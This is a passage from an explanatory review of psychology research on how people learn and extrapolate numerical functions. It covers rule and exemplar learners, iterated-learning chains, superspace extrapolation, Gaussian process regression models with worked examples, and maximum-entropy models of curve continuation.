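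The students' answers for the arch were similarly asymmetric. They matched a straight continuation at high doses but fell below it at low doses, perhaps because people expect an input near zero to produce an output near zero.

Students' overestimates of the rising curve at low doses are consistent with this. A straight continuation of that curve reaches about 70 at a dose of 1, where the correct output is 8, so students' answers could be well below 70 and still be too high.

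If this explanation is right, the error on the linear function comes from a belief people held before training, so a model of how they store the examples cannot fully explain it. One advantage of the later Gaussian process accounts is that they can represent such a belief directly, as a prior over functions.

### Rule learners and exemplar learners

The two students who repeated old outputs at both ends of the arch behaved much as ALM would. In 2014, McDaniel and colleagues asked whether such differences are a lasting feature of how someone learns. Their participants trained near the bottom of a V-shaped function, where all the outputs were low. Everyone could predict the outputs for new inputs within the training range. Outside it, some continued the two arms of the V upwards, while others kept giving low outputs like those they had seen in training. McDaniel and colleagues called the first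 group rule learners and the second exemplar learners.

Researchers still use this task to sort participants. *Individual Differences in Student Learning* uses a version in which people imagine that NASA has hired them to study an organism from Mars that absorbs an element called Zebon and releases one called Beros. For the V-shaped function, they train on 20 amounts of Zebon, the odd numbers from 81 to 119, ten times each.

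The V task separates people who extrapolate from people who don't, but it doesn't show that those who extrapolate are "rule learners". They may have learned a general rule or only extended the last few examples. Each arm of a V is a straight line, so EXAM would continue both arms correctly without learning that the function is a V. A function with curved arms could distinguish the two explanations.

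Still, the distinction predicts performance on other tasks. According to the survey of this research in Herzog and Goldwater's *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (2025), people who extrapolated the V were also more likely to discover rules in a different task. In university biology and chemistry courses, the two groups did equally well on exam questions about material they had seen, but the rule learners did better when they had to apply it to something new.

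Rule learners may compare one trial with the next, while exemplar learners may store each trial separately. In experiments that fit this idea, Goldwater and colleagues taught people categories that they could learn either from surface features or from a rule about how the parts of each item related to one another. Rule learners found the relational rule when successive items usually came from the same category, but relied on surface features when the categories alternated more often. Exemplar learners relied on surface features in both cases.

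Comparing trials requires a person to hold several in mind, and McDaniel and colleagues found that rule learners had greater working memory capacity. Herzog and Goldwater tested whether capacity explains the difference between rule and exemplar learners. They gave people five tasks that could reveal a rule or exemplar strategy, and three tests of working memory. The strategy tasks shared a common factor, but it was unrelated to working memory. Despite this common factor, people can change strategy. Other research they surveyed found that some do so during a task when their first approach is going badly, and that instructions to compare examples can help people find a rule.

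The V task has also revived Brehmer's idea that people first find a type of rule and then adjust its numbers. Anderson and Seow (2022), in *Discontinuities in function learning*, repeated the 2014 experiment and found that some participants' errors dropped abruptly during training. The polynomial model, EXAM and POLE all learn by gradual adjustment, which did not produce such drops in simulations. The evidence is preliminary and concerns only some learners, but a gradual model that fits the group's average learning curve would miss their sudden improvement.

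### Rules that people learn but do not apply

Kwantes and Neal argued that people show they have learned a concept only if they do reasonably well on new items both inside and outside the training range. Said and Fischer accept that accurate extrapolation requires a rule, but they think someone can know the rule and still extrapolate badly.

In their bacteria experiments, they sorted people by comparing their errors with those of two simple continuations of the training data. For the first culture, the number of bacteria was 1500 − e^(0.045(*t* + 50) + 2), and training ended at *t* = 40 with about 1,076 bacteria. At *t* = 65, the correct number was 194, while a line through the last two training examples gives 649 and a flat continuation gives 1,076. People who did clearly better than the line were classed as rule learners, those between the line and the flat continuation as exemplar learners,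 and those who did worse than the flat continuation as simple exemplar learners.

This method classified fewer than 20 percent of participants as rule learners, although more than half chose the correct shape from the pictures and more than a quarter also chose the correct steepness. Those classified as rule learners chose the correct shape only slightly more often than the exemplar learners (65 percent against 61). So either many exemplar learners knew the shape, as Said and Fischer conclude, or people can choose the correct picture while knowing much less than the rule.

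Their second experiment replaced the pictures with a task that gave less help. Its 660 participants either typed predictions one at a time, typed them on a page that showed all their earlier predictions for the culture, or placed points on a grid. Seeing the earlier predictions did not help. The average relative error for the first culture was 1.54 with them and 1.53 without, so forgetting earlier predictions probably did not hold people back.

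The grid format mattered for the first culture, but for the second almost the whole difference between grid users and those who typed came from a change in scoring. With the new scoring, Said and Fischer classified 50 percent of grid users as having understood the first culture and 57 percent the second. Among those who typed, the figures were 19 and 17 percent. When Said and Fischer applied the original error measure to the grid, 45 percent counted as rule learners for the first culture and only 16 percent for the second.

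One of the new methods was also easy to pass by accident. In its loosest form, the points had to keep falling, and the overall slope to the last point had to be steeper than the slope to the second. Someone who meant to draw a falling straight line but clicked slightly inaccurately would pass about half the time, and the actual pass rates were 48 and 56 percent. When each slope had to be steeper than the one before, the rates fell to 20 and 29 percent.

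Under a second method, which is harder to pass by chance, people counted as having understood the shape if an exponential curve fitted their points with at least 25 percent less error than a straight line. By this measure, 52 percent understood the first culture and 59 percent the second. So some people probably know more about a function's shape than their typed numbers suggest, although the size of the gap depends heavily on how one measures it.

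*Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle* suggests that this could happen because a learner may settle on a type of function before learning its exact numbers. A learner could know that a culture is shrinking faster and faster and still type predictions that are hundreds of bacteria too high.

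## What people expect when the data say little (2007 to 2012)

By 2006, the order in which people learned functions and the errors they made at low inputs suggested that they expect outputs to start near zero and rise with inputs. But most people in these experiments had seen dozens or hundreds of examples, so it was hard to separate what they had expected beforehand from what they had just learned. Over the next few years, psychologists tried two ways of reducing the influence of the examples. In iterated learning, a function passes along a chain of people, each of whom learns from the previous person's answers. In superspace extrapolation, the examples cover so little of the possible inputs that very different functions fit them equally well.

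### Why a chain of learners returns to its prior

Researchers had used iterated learning to model how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where a chain of learners ends up if they all share a prior and update it by Bayes' rule. They assumed that learners sample hypotheses, so a learner who gives a hypothesis a probability of 30 percent after seeing the examples adopts it 30 percent of the time.

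For functions, the argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that a learner somewhere in the chain holds each function *f* with its prior probability, P(*f*).
2. This learner gives a set of answers *d* with probability P(*d* | *f*). Across all the functions the learner might hold, the probability of those answers is P(*d*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*) P(*f*).
3. The next learner studies *d* and adopts a function *g* with probability P(*d* | *g*) P(*g*) / P(*d*).
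4. To find how often the next learner adopts *g* overall, multiply this by P(*d*) and add up the results for every possible *d*. P(*d*) cancels, which leaves P(*g*) × Σ P(*d* | *g*). The sum equals 1, because some set of answers must occur, so the result is P(*g*).

The next learner therefore holds each function with its prior probability, and so does every learner after that. A standard theorem shows that a chain approaches this state from any starting point. The main condition is that the chain can move from any function to any other in some number of steps. This condition fails if learners never make errors and no two functions ever produce the same answers, because every later learner would then copy the first.

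Suppose learners consider only a rising line and a falling line, and give the rising line a prior probability of 80 percent. Each learner's answers point to the line they hold 90 percent of the time and the other line 10 percent of the time. A learner who sees answers that point to the falling line will still adopt the rising line 31 percent of the time. The table shows the chance that each learner holds the rising line.

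| Learner | First learner holds the rising line | First learner holds the falling line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 91% | 37% |
| 3 | 86% | 57% |
| 5 | 82% | 74% |
| 9 | 80% | 79% |

The starting function enters the chain only once, but the prior affects every learner.

### Thirty-two chains of students

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky tested this prediction in 2007 with 288 psychology students, in 32 chains of nine. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and set the height of a vertical bar, with length and height both between 1 and 100. During training, another bar then showed the correct height. After 50 training pairs, each shown once, the student answered 50 test trials without feedback, half of them on new lengths. Without the students' knowledge, these answers became the next student's training pairs.

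Of the 32 chains, eight started with the line *y* = *x*, eight with the line *y* = 101 − *x*, eight with a U-shaped curve, and eight with random pairs. By the end, 28 had settled on an increasing line, most of them within a few generations. Excluding the eight that started with an increasing line, 20 out of 24 did so. Three chains ended on a decreasing line, and one never settled.

The changes also went mainly in one direction. All eight chains that started with the decreasing line passed it on at least once, but at least five of them ended on an increasing line. No chain that started with the increasing line switched to a decreasing one.

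In 2015, Lucas and colleagues pointed out that students in the intermediate generations of these chains often preserved a decreasing line when they received one. These students probably found a decreasing line plausible, even if they preferred an increasing one. Many also treated noisy examples as two overlapping relationships, such as a falling line and a rising one. A model that fits one function to all the examples would not predict this.

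The experiment's training inputs were spread over the whole scale, so it did not test extrapolation directly. But if people drift towards increasing lines when the examples follow a different pattern, they should rely on the same expectation at least as much where they have no examples.

### What the chains can show about a prior

The argument above assumes sampling. Griffiths and Kalish defend this assumption by pointing to probability matching, the well-established finding that people often choose options in proportion to their probability instead of always choosing the most likely one. They also show that the answers converge in the same way if learners average over all the functions they consider plausible.

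The result changes if learners always choose the most probable function. In the example with two lines, with any prior between 50 and 90 percent in favor of the rising line, they would adopt whichever line the answers pointed to, and the chain would be on each line half the time. If half of all sets of answers instead fit both lines equally well, learners who received one of these sets would always choose the rising line. The chain would then be on that line 92 percent of the time, again with any prior in that range, so a preference of 51 percent would look like one of 92 percent.

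*Simplicity and Specificity in Language* makes the same point about languages, where weak learning biases may be enough to produce features that almost every language shares. The student chains are therefore good evidence for the direction of people's bias, but a result of 20 chains out of 24 doesn't imply a prior probability of 83 percent. The same caution would apply to a chain of neural networks because, as Griffiths and Kalish note, gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, can amount to choosing the single most probable hypothesis.

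The argument also assumes that everyone has the same prior. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated chains of learners with different priors. In one simulation, half the learners weakly expected a quantity to be 0 and the other half firmly expected it to be 1. With the default settings, the average belief in the chain is 0.75, although the two priors average 0.5, because the uncertain learners move a long way towards what they hear and the confident ones barely move. Ferdinand and Zuidema's earlier simulation, in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule* (2009), did not show this distortion, probably because its learners all held their beliefs equally strongly.

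Navarro and colleagues found the same effect with real answers. They asked Americans and Australians who would win the 2016 Australian election, after a knowledgeable but tipsy friend had suggested a name. The Americans mostly followed the friend's suggestion, while the Australians mostly did not. They then built chains from these answers, using each answer as the next person's advice. Malcolm Turnbull, the Australians' favorite, became the most common answer even when Australians made up only 10 to 20 percent of a chain.

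Even when chains contained only Americans, their answers differed from those other Americans gave when asked directly. Gordon Brown, a former British prime minister, received 42 percent of the answers in the chains but 23 percent in the direct estimates. Navarro and colleagues concluded that iterated learning is a doubtful way to measure individual biases when people differ.

A mixture of learners could have produced the final count in the function experiment too. Suppose that one student in five always answers with an increasing line, and the other four reproduce what they saw. After nine students, 87 percent of chains that started with something else would have reached an increasing line (1 − 0.8⁹), which is close to the 83 percent in the experiment. The real students did not all fit these two types, since three chains that began with the curve or random pairs produced a decreasing line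 at some point, which neither type would do. But a minority with strong expectations may have had more influence than the rest.

One way to avoid this problem is to run a chain within one person, whose answers on one trial determine what they see on the next. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, in *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, describe a method that allows chains within or between people. According to *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall*, at least one study found largely the same biases within people as between them. In that paper's own experiment, on memory for visual patterns, errors were more alike within a person than between people.

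Learners must also judge correctly how reliable their examples are. In another simulation by Navarro and colleagues, jurors shared a prior but trusted one another's opinions too much, and the chain exaggerated the prior. The students in the function experiment may have had a similar problem, because the computer showed them the previous student's guesses as correct answers.

### Memory and the response bars

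*Homogeneity of Memory Errors* also raises the question of whether increasing lines survive in the function chains because they are easier to store or because people guess them when they remember nothing. Griffiths and Kalish would count both as part of the prior, which in their analysis covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier to adopt, including limits on working memory.

This makes the mathematics consistent, but the difference still matters for predicting extrapolation. A limit on what students can store from 50 passing bars need not affect how they continue a curve that stays in view. There is also no reason to expect that limit in a network that can use all its examples at once.

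Forgetting can explain why the U-shaped curve disappeared, since a line is easier to remember. It does not explain why so many decreasing lines turned into increasing ones, because both kinds of line take two numbers to describe.

The response scale could explain that difference. Both bars ran from 1 to 100, so a student who had learned nothing could produce *y* = *x* by making the second bar about as full as the first. This may be why the chains settled on a slope of one and an intercept of zero in particular. A version of the experiment in which a fuller bar meant a smaller output would help show whether students were matching the bars out of habit or relying on a belief about functions.

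Other evidence for the broader preference does not depend on matching bars. Lucas and colleagues point out that the order of difficulty in learning functions agrees with people's explicit judgments of how probable the relationships are. The students who learned about "Substance X" also had input and output scales of different sizes, yet their answers at low doses fell below a straight continuation of the arch.

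### Learning from a thin slice of the inputs

Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012) made the data less informative in a different way in *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*. In superspace extrapolation, the training inputs lie in an *n*-dimensional space, and the learner must make predictions for an (*n* + 1)-dimensional space that contains it. For a function of one input, people would have to learn from a single example, which seemed unreasonable to ask. The researchers therefore used two inputs, *x* and *y*. The training examples lay along one line through the square of possible input pairs, and the test covered the whole square.

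The 33 participants saw the inputs as two horizontal bars and adjusted a third bar to predict the output. They trained on 40 evenly spaced examples and had to correct any answer that was off by more than 4 percent of the scale. They then made 56 predictions without feedback, 36 of them on a grid covering the square. After each of the five functions, participants described in words what they thought it was.

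The training examples for the average of the two inputs did little to determine the function. On a scale from 0 to 1, they lay on a line from about *x* = 0.33, *y* = 0.08 to *x* = 0.67, *y* = 0.92. The rule 0.15 + 0.71*y*, which ignores *x*, fits every example on that line as well as the average does. For a new pair with *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.1, the average is 0.50, but the other rule gives 0.22, and copying the output of the nearest training example gives 0.36.

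Participants also learned rotated versions of some functions. Lucas, Sterling and Kemp rotated each of these functions and its training line a quarter turn around the center of the square. Rotation doesn't change the distances between points, so a learner who relies only on distance should do equally well on both versions. The table gives participants' average test errors.

| Original function | Error | Rotated version | Error |
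|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0.039 | 1 − *y* | 0.055 |
| Average of *x* and *y* | 0.071 | Average of *x* and 1 − *y* | 0.151 |
| *x* times *y* | 0.092 | *x* times 1 − *y* | 0.140 |
| Difference between *x* and *y* | 0.123 | Difference between *x* and 1 − *y* | 0.247 |
| Larger of *x* and *y* | 0.046 | Larger of *x* and 1 − *y* | 0.130 |

People did worse on all the rotated versions, and only the gap in the first row was small enough to be due to chance. For each original function, the true formula fitted most participants' predictions better than any alternative. Many participants also described the original functions correctly, for example as "the larger of the two values". Descriptions of the rotated functions showed confusion more often.

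These results are hard to explain with models based on similarity. EXAM predicts from the nearest stored examples, so rotation should not affect its predictions. POLE can fit the training line with infinitely many flat surfaces, and nothing in the examples favors one of them. When Lucas, Sterling and Kemp fitted POLE to their data, its predictions depended on only one of the two inputs, a pattern that participants' predictions generally did not follow. A model that combined similarity with explicit rules did better, although the researchers had added its three nonlinear rules themselves.

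The rotated functions provide some further evidence that people prefer increasing relationships. The average of *x* and *y* and the average of *x* and 1 − *y* are equally simple flat surfaces that differ only in whether the output rises or falls with *y*, but people's errors were twice as large when it fell. People can still extrapolate decreasing relationships, since they learned 1 − *y* alone almost as well as *x*. The difficulty seems to come mainly from combining a decreasing effect with another input.

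The bars may have helped here as well. Of the two functions with the smallest errors, one required participants only to copy a bar, and the other only to copy the longer of two. Lucas, Sterling and Kemp suggest that people could learn 1 − *y* by attending to the part of the bar on the other side of the slider. A product is harder to read off a pair of bars, yet multiplication still fitted most participants' predictions best. This is therefore stronger evidence that they brought a rule to the task, though perhaps as few as 11 people completed each version of a function.

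## Gaussian process regression joins rules and similarity (2008 to 2015)

Rule models and exemplar models began as rival accounts of what people learn from examples. In *Modeling human function learning with Gaussian processes* (2008), Griffiths, Lucas and colleagues asked how an ideal statistician would solve the same problem, which statisticians call regression. Bayesian regression can either estimate a formula or compare a new input with the old ones. Both methods give the same predictions, so Griffiths and colleagues argued that rules and similarity are two ways of describing the same solution. In 2015, Lucas and colleagues extended the model and tested it on more of the known results.

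### From an uncertain line to a kernel

Suppose a learner is sure that a function is a straight line, *y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*, but does not know the intercept *b*₀ or the slope *b*₁. Before seeing any examples, the learner gives each a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every pair of values defines a line, so this prior over the intercept and slope is also a prior over functions. Wilson (2026), in *Gaussian Processes*, opens a lecture on the subject with this case.

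The outputs at two inputs *x* and *x*′ vary together, because they share an intercept and a slope. Their covariance is

k(*x*, *x*′) = Var(*b*₀) + *x* *x*′ Var(*b*₁) = 1 + *x* *x*′

A Gaussian process (GP) models a function's outputs as jointly normal. Instead of writing a formula for the function, the modeler chooses a kernel, such as the linear kernel, which gives the covariance between the outputs at any two inputs. The main restriction is that these covariances must never imply a negative variance for any weighted sum of outputs.

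Another common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, also called the radial basis kernel:

k(*x*, *x*′) = *s*² exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here *s*² is the variance of the output at any input before the learner has seen data, and ℓ is the length scale. Lucas and colleagues leave out the 2, which only rescales ℓ. With *s*² and ℓ both set to 1, outputs at inputs one unit apart have a correlation of 0.61, and outputs at inputs three units apart have a correlation of 0.01. This prior favors smooth functions but does not favor rising, falling or straight ones.

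### The prediction and its uncertainty

With a single example, the calculation is short. If the input *x*₁ produced the output *t*₁, the prediction for a new input *z* is

m(*z*) = *t*₁ × k(*x*₁, *z*) / (k(*x*₁, *x*₁) + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the observed outputs. The prediction is the old output, scaled by how strongly the two inputs are related. Several examples partly repeat one another's information, and the general formulas correct for this overlap:

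m(*z*) = **k**ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **t**

v(*z*) = k(*z*, *z*) − **k**ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ **k**

The symbols are:

- **t**, the column of observed outputs *t*₁ to *t*ₙ
- K, the table of kernel values for every pair of training inputs
- **k**, the column of kernel values between each training input and the new input *z*
- I, the identity matrix, which adds the noise variance to each example's own entry in K
- ᵀ, which turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹, which inverts a matrix

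The posterior mean m(*z*) is the prediction, and the posterior variance v(*z*) measures the remaining uncertainty about the function's value. These formulas assume the prior mean is zero everywhere. The observed outputs do not appear in v(*z*), so for a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs lie.

The mean can also be written as a sum over stored examples. If we first work out the column **a** = (K + σ²I)⁻¹**t**, then

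m(*z*) = *a*₁ k(*x*₁, *z*) + … + *a*ₙ k(*x*ₙ, *z*)

Each example has one coefficient and contributes in proportion to its similarity to the new input, much as in an exemplar model.

### One example with two kernels

Take the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), with no noise. Under the linear kernel, K has 2 and 5 on its diagonal and 3 elsewhere, which gives coefficients of −1 and 1. The input 4 has a kernel value of 5 with the first example and 9 with the second, so the prediction is −5 + 9 = 4. For any input *z*, the sum is

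−(1 + *z*) + (1 + 2*z*) = *z*

A weighted sum over two remembered examples has turned into the rule *y* = *x*.

Under the squared-exponential kernel with *s* = ℓ = 1, the coefficients are −0.34 and 2.20. The input 4 has kernel values of only 0.01 and 0.14 with the two examples, so the prediction is about 0.3. The table gives each prediction with its standard deviation, the square root of v(*z*).

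| Input | Linear kernel | Squared-exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 ± 0 | 1.65 ± 0.17 |
| 3 | 3 ± 0 | 1.29 ± 0.74 |
| 4 | 4 ± 0 | 0.29 ± 0.99 |
| 6 | 6 ± 0 | 0.00 ± 1.00 |

The kernels nearly agree between the examples. Beyond them, the squared-exponential prediction returns to the prior mean of zero, and its standard deviation returns to its prior value of 1. The linear kernel's prediction has no uncertainty, because two exact points determine a line. This certainty depends on the assumption that the function is a line, and the model would be equally certain if that assumption were wrong.

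The length scale sets how soon the prediction falls back toward zero. With ℓ = 10 instead of 1, the squared-exponential kernel predicts 3.88 at an input of 4, close to the linear answer, but 0.02 at an input of 40. A smooth kernel can therefore continue a trend for some distance beyond the training data.

### Why the two methods agree

To explain the result of the linear example, we compare a learner who estimates an intercept and slope with one who uses only the kernel. Let X be a table with one row (1, *x*ᵢ) for each example, **u** the column (1, *z*) for the new input, and Σ the prior covariance of the intercept and slope.

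1. The rule learner applies Bayes' rule to the intercept and slope. Their posterior mean is **b** = (XᵀX + σ²Σ⁻¹)⁻¹Xᵀ**t**, and the prediction is **u**ᵀ**b**.
2. The same prior implies a kernel. The covariances among the training outputs are K = XΣXᵀ, and those with the new output are **k** = XΣ**u**.
3. With these values, the GP formula for the mean becomes **u**ᵀΣXᵀ(XΣXᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹**t**.
4. The products (XᵀX + σ²Σ⁻¹)ΣXᵀ and Xᵀ(XΣXᵀ + σ²I) both multiply out to XᵀXΣXᵀ + σ²Xᵀ. Moving the two bracketed terms to the opposite sides gives ΣXᵀ(XΣXᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ = (XᵀX + σ²Σ⁻¹)⁻¹Xᵀ, so the predictions in steps 1 and 3 are equal.

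We can check this by adding noise with a variance of 0.01 to the example. The rule learner estimates an intercept of 0.028 and a slope of 0.981, and predicts 3.95 at an input of 4. The GP also predicts 3.95, but it does so without computing a slope, by multiplying the first output by −1.822 and the second by 2.888 and adding the results.

The same argument applies to curves. If each row of X also contains *x*², the learner estimates a quadratic, and the kernel becomes 1 + *xx*′ + *x*²*x*′² when the prior variances are 1. Any of Carroll's weighted sums of simple functions has a kernel in the same way, provided the prior over the weights is normal. The standard textbook, Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), calls the two methods the weight-space view and the function-space view.

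A kernel can also be converted into a rule, though the rule may need infinitely many terms. For example, using the squared-exponential kernel with unit variance and length scale is equivalent to estimating a separate weight for each of the functions *x*ⁿ exp(−*x*²/2)/√(*n*!), with *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. No one could write out this rule in full, but the kernel gives its predictions directly.

Psychologists therefore cannot tell from predictions alone whether a person estimates a formula or compares examples, if the formula's prior matches the similarity measure. Experiments can still show which prior a person has. For instance, a preference for straight lines is a property of the kernel, however the person calculates.

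The equivalence is not exact for every earlier exemplar model. Griffiths and colleagues said in 2008 that ALM, the associative network from the 1997 comparison, had a close relative among GPs but no direct formal counterpart. The difference matters outside the training range. After the two examples above, ALM would predict about 2 for an input of 4, whereas the squared-exponential GP predicts 0.3. Radford Neal showed in 1994 that neural networks with infinitely many hidden units do have an exact GP counterpart, so one can determine their inductive bias from a kernel.

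### The full model

A single kernel cannot represent the mixed expectations people seem to have, so the full model combines four types of function: rising lines, falling lines, quadratics and smooth nonlinear functions. Each type is a GP with its own kernel and prior probability. On scales from 0 to 1, the rising lines have an average intercept of 0 and slope of 1, and the falling lines have an average intercept of 1 and slope of −1. A learner who assumes a rising line and has little data therefore predicts values close to *y* = *x* instead of zero.

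Griffiths and colleagues gave the four types of function probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.09 and 0.01. Lucas and colleagues changed these to the ratio 8 : 1 : 0.1 : 0.01, which gives rising lines a probability of 88 percent and smooth nonlinear functions about 0.1 percent.

Bayes' rule then updates these probabilities. For a GP, the probability of the examples under each type is the joint normal density of the observed outputs:

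ln P(**t** | type) = −½ **t**ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹**t** − ½ ln|K + σ²I| − (*n*/2) ln 2π

(If a type has a nonzero prior mean, that mean is first subtracted from **t**.) The first term penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the kernel. The second penalizes kernels that spread their probability over many outputs. For the points (1, 1) and (2, 2), the linear kernel's density is 3.7 times the squared-exponential kernel's. A learner who started with a weight of 8 on the linear kernel and 0.01 on the squared-exponential kernel would, after seeing these points, favor the linear one by about 3,000 to 1 and predict just under 4 at an input of 4.

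Enough contrary evidence reverses such a preference for straight lines. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, each point that misses the best line by 0.3 makes the line about 90 times less probable, so two or three of these points outweigh a prior ratio of 800 to 1 in the line's favor.

The model estimates the kernels' settings, such as the length scale, along with the kernel type, using a sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler alternates between drawing a type given the current settings and proposing small changes to the settings, which it accepts or rejects according to how well they explain the data. Lucas and colleagues ran 8,000 rounds.

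This version still assumes one output for each input, plus noise. But pressing a hybrid car's accelerator can have different effects depending on whether the engine is running, and the driver may not know whether it is. Lucas and colleagues therefore added a version that allows the examples to come from several relationships. After *N* examples have been assigned to relationships, the next one joins a relationship that has *n*ₖ members with probability *n*ₖ/(*N* + α), and starts a new one with probability α/(*N* + α). After ten examples from one relationship, the chance of a new one is 1 in 11 when α = 1, and 1 in 2 when α = 10. In the most elaborate version, examples with nearby inputs are also more likely to share a relationship. Each relationship then acts as an expert for its own region of inputs, as in POLE.

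### Order of difficulty and extrapolation

McDaniel and Busemeyer had collected people's average errors on 13 functions from four experiments, along with the errors of ALM and three hybrid networks. Each hybrid had units for different versions of one kind of rule, either polynomial, Fourier (sums of waves) or logistic (S-shaped). Lucas and colleagues added their GP models to this comparison, then tested extrapolation on the three functions from the 1997 experiment. The table gives the correlations with people, with a dash where Lucas and colleagues reported no score.

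| Model | Difficulty | Difficulty, ranks only | Line | Rising curve | Arch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALM | .83 | .55 | – | – | – |
| Polynomial hybrid | .45 | .51 | – | – | – |
| Fourier hybrid | .45 | .51 | – | – | – |
| Logistic hybrid | .93 | .77 | – | – | – |
| EXAM | – | – | .999 | .997 | .961 |
| GP, lines only | .66 | .72 | .996 | .972 | .277 |
| GP, smooth kernel only | .93 | .80 | .996 | .989 | .921 |
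| GP, all four types | .89 | .74 | .996 | .971 | .513 |
| GP, several local relationships | .93 | .79 | .996 | .982 | .957 |

According to Lucas and colleagues, every single-relationship GP except two fit the difficulty data better than any rival. Their figures do not quite support this, because the logistic hybrid beats the GP with all four relationship types on both measures.

The correlations for difficulty also depend heavily on the periodic function, where people's errors were by far the largest. None of these GPs has a periodic kernel, so they predict this function badly too, which raises their correlations. Without the periodic function, the same figures give correlations of .76 for the GP with several local relationships, .76 for the logistic hybrid and .48 for ALM. Lucas and colleagues list the missing kernel as a basic omission, which they made to keep the model simpler.

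A correlation also doesn't measure the size of errors. In the 1997 experiment, people's average error on the linear function was 0.10, compared with less than 0.01 for the GP with several local relationships. Some of this gap is expected because people, unlike the model, also make mistakes when they set a response bar.

In the extrapolation test, the correlations for the line barely distinguish the models. Any model that predicts a rising straight line will correlate almost perfectly with people's answers, even if its slope is wrong, so the students' underestimates cannot affect the score. The correlations for the arch distinguish the models much better, and EXAM and the GP with several local relationships are almost tied on them.

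EXAM's modelers had fitted two parameters separately for each function, which helped its scores. The 2008 GPs had no fitted parameters. In 2015, Lucas and colleagues used the same settings for the difficulty and extrapolation tests, but chose them from a small grid to maximize the correlation with people's results. The GPs therefore did about as well as the best earlier models on these two tests, with less tuning.

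### Several answers to one input

The experiments on knowledge partitioning are harder for most models. In one, the training points formed two line segments with the same slope but different intercepts, separated by a gap. For inputs in the gap, many people gave some answers that fit one line and some that fit the other.

Lucas and colleagues had data from 12 of the participants, four from each of three experiments. In the experiment with the gap, the single-relationship GP followed the overall trend but could not produce two clusters of answers. Both versions with several relationships could. Among the earlier models they reviewed, only POLE had done this. Lucas and colleagues compared the models with people visually, by plotting people's answers over the models' predicted probabilities, and reported no fit statistic. The plots show that the model can produce such answers, but not how often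 it would predict them correctly for a new person.

The GP with several local relationships was also tested on iterated learning, in chains like those of the students. Chains that began with a rising line kept it, and the others drifted towards one. Falling lines lasted longer than U-shaped or random patterns, as they had with people. Some of the U-shaped chains passed through a stage with both a rising and a falling line. POLE also produced this stage, but EXAM did not.

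Lucas and colleagues took the model's 8:1 ratio of rising to falling lines from this same experiment, so its drift towards rising lines is not independent evidence for the model. The intermediate stages of the chains are better evidence. The model's chains converged more slowly than the students'. Lucas and colleagues suggest that people may expect rising lines more strongly than the model does, may dismiss some examples as anomalies, or may differ from one another.

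### What people compute and how they compute it

The GP model describes which predictions follow from a set of expectations and examples, not the steps a person takes to reach them. Lucas and colleagues intend this, and say that the mind might carry out the calculation with something like EXAM or POLE. In that case, they would expect the process model to fit people's answers at least as well as the GP model, because it would also capture quirks of the procedure.

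This position is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to refute, because a better score for EXAM would not count against it. Evidence against the model could come from a pattern that no plausible prior explains, such as an effect of the order in which people see the examples, since the GP makes the same predictions for any order. The GP also assumes perfect memory for every training pair, which nobody has after 200 trials, so some of what the model treats as noise in the function may be forgetting.

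GP regression is also computationally demanding, since it usually involves inverting a matrix with a row for every example. *Sampling Heuristics for Active Function Learning* (2023) still uses the GP to represent what a learner knows, but examines which simpler strategies people use to choose their own examples. A less accurate strategy can still be the best one for someone with limited time and memory. Schulz (2019), in *Précis for "Towards a unifying theory of generalization"*, also accepts that GP regression explains many of the known results, and builds a broader theory on it.

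### Rough curves and typical continuations

Segert and Cohen (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Function Learning*, proposed a simpler calculation and reported two effects that GP models had missed. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose, among all the probability distributions that match certain observed statistics, the one that is otherwise most uncertain. Segert and Cohen used statistics that measure how values a few steps apart vary together. A theorem by John Burg shows that the resulting distribution has a simple form:

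*Y*ᵢ = *w*₁*Y*ᵢ₋₁ + *w*₂*Y*ᵢ₋₂ + … + *w*_L *Y*ᵢ₋_L + noise

In an autoregressive model, each value is a weighted sum of the previous *L* values, plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. With *L* = 2 and weights of 2 and −1, the model continues the sequence 9, 15, 21 with 27 and 33. With other weights, it can continue a wave. The learner estimates the weights from the visible part of the curve and doesn't need a list of function types or a large matrix.

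Their first experiment tested whether people match the roughness of a curve when they continue it. Participants saw 45 curves, each with a rough, an intermediate and a smooth continuation to choose from. All the curves came from Matérn kernels, which are like the squared-exponential kernel but have an extra setting for local roughness. The 43 participants who passed the attention checks chose the continuation with matching roughness 79 percent of the time. Thirty-four did so fairly consistently, while the other nine usually preferred a smoother continuation.

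The GP model mostly chose curves that were too smooth, even though Segert and Cohen gave it the kernel that had generated each visible curve. It scored each continuation by its probability density, which is highest for curves close to the average prediction. This average was nearly flat, so smooth curves stayed closer to it than rough ones. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, even though 100 tosses usually include about 40 tails.

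The maximum-entropy model instead scored a continuation by predicting each point from the previous ones and checking whether the errors had the same average size as in the visible curve. With a window of *L* = 5, it almost always chose the continuation that matched the visible curve's roughness. With *L* = 40, it overfitted the visible curve, underestimated the noise and chose smoother continuations, as the nine participants did. It fitted 41 of the 43 people better than the GP did, and 35 after a penalty for its extra parameter.

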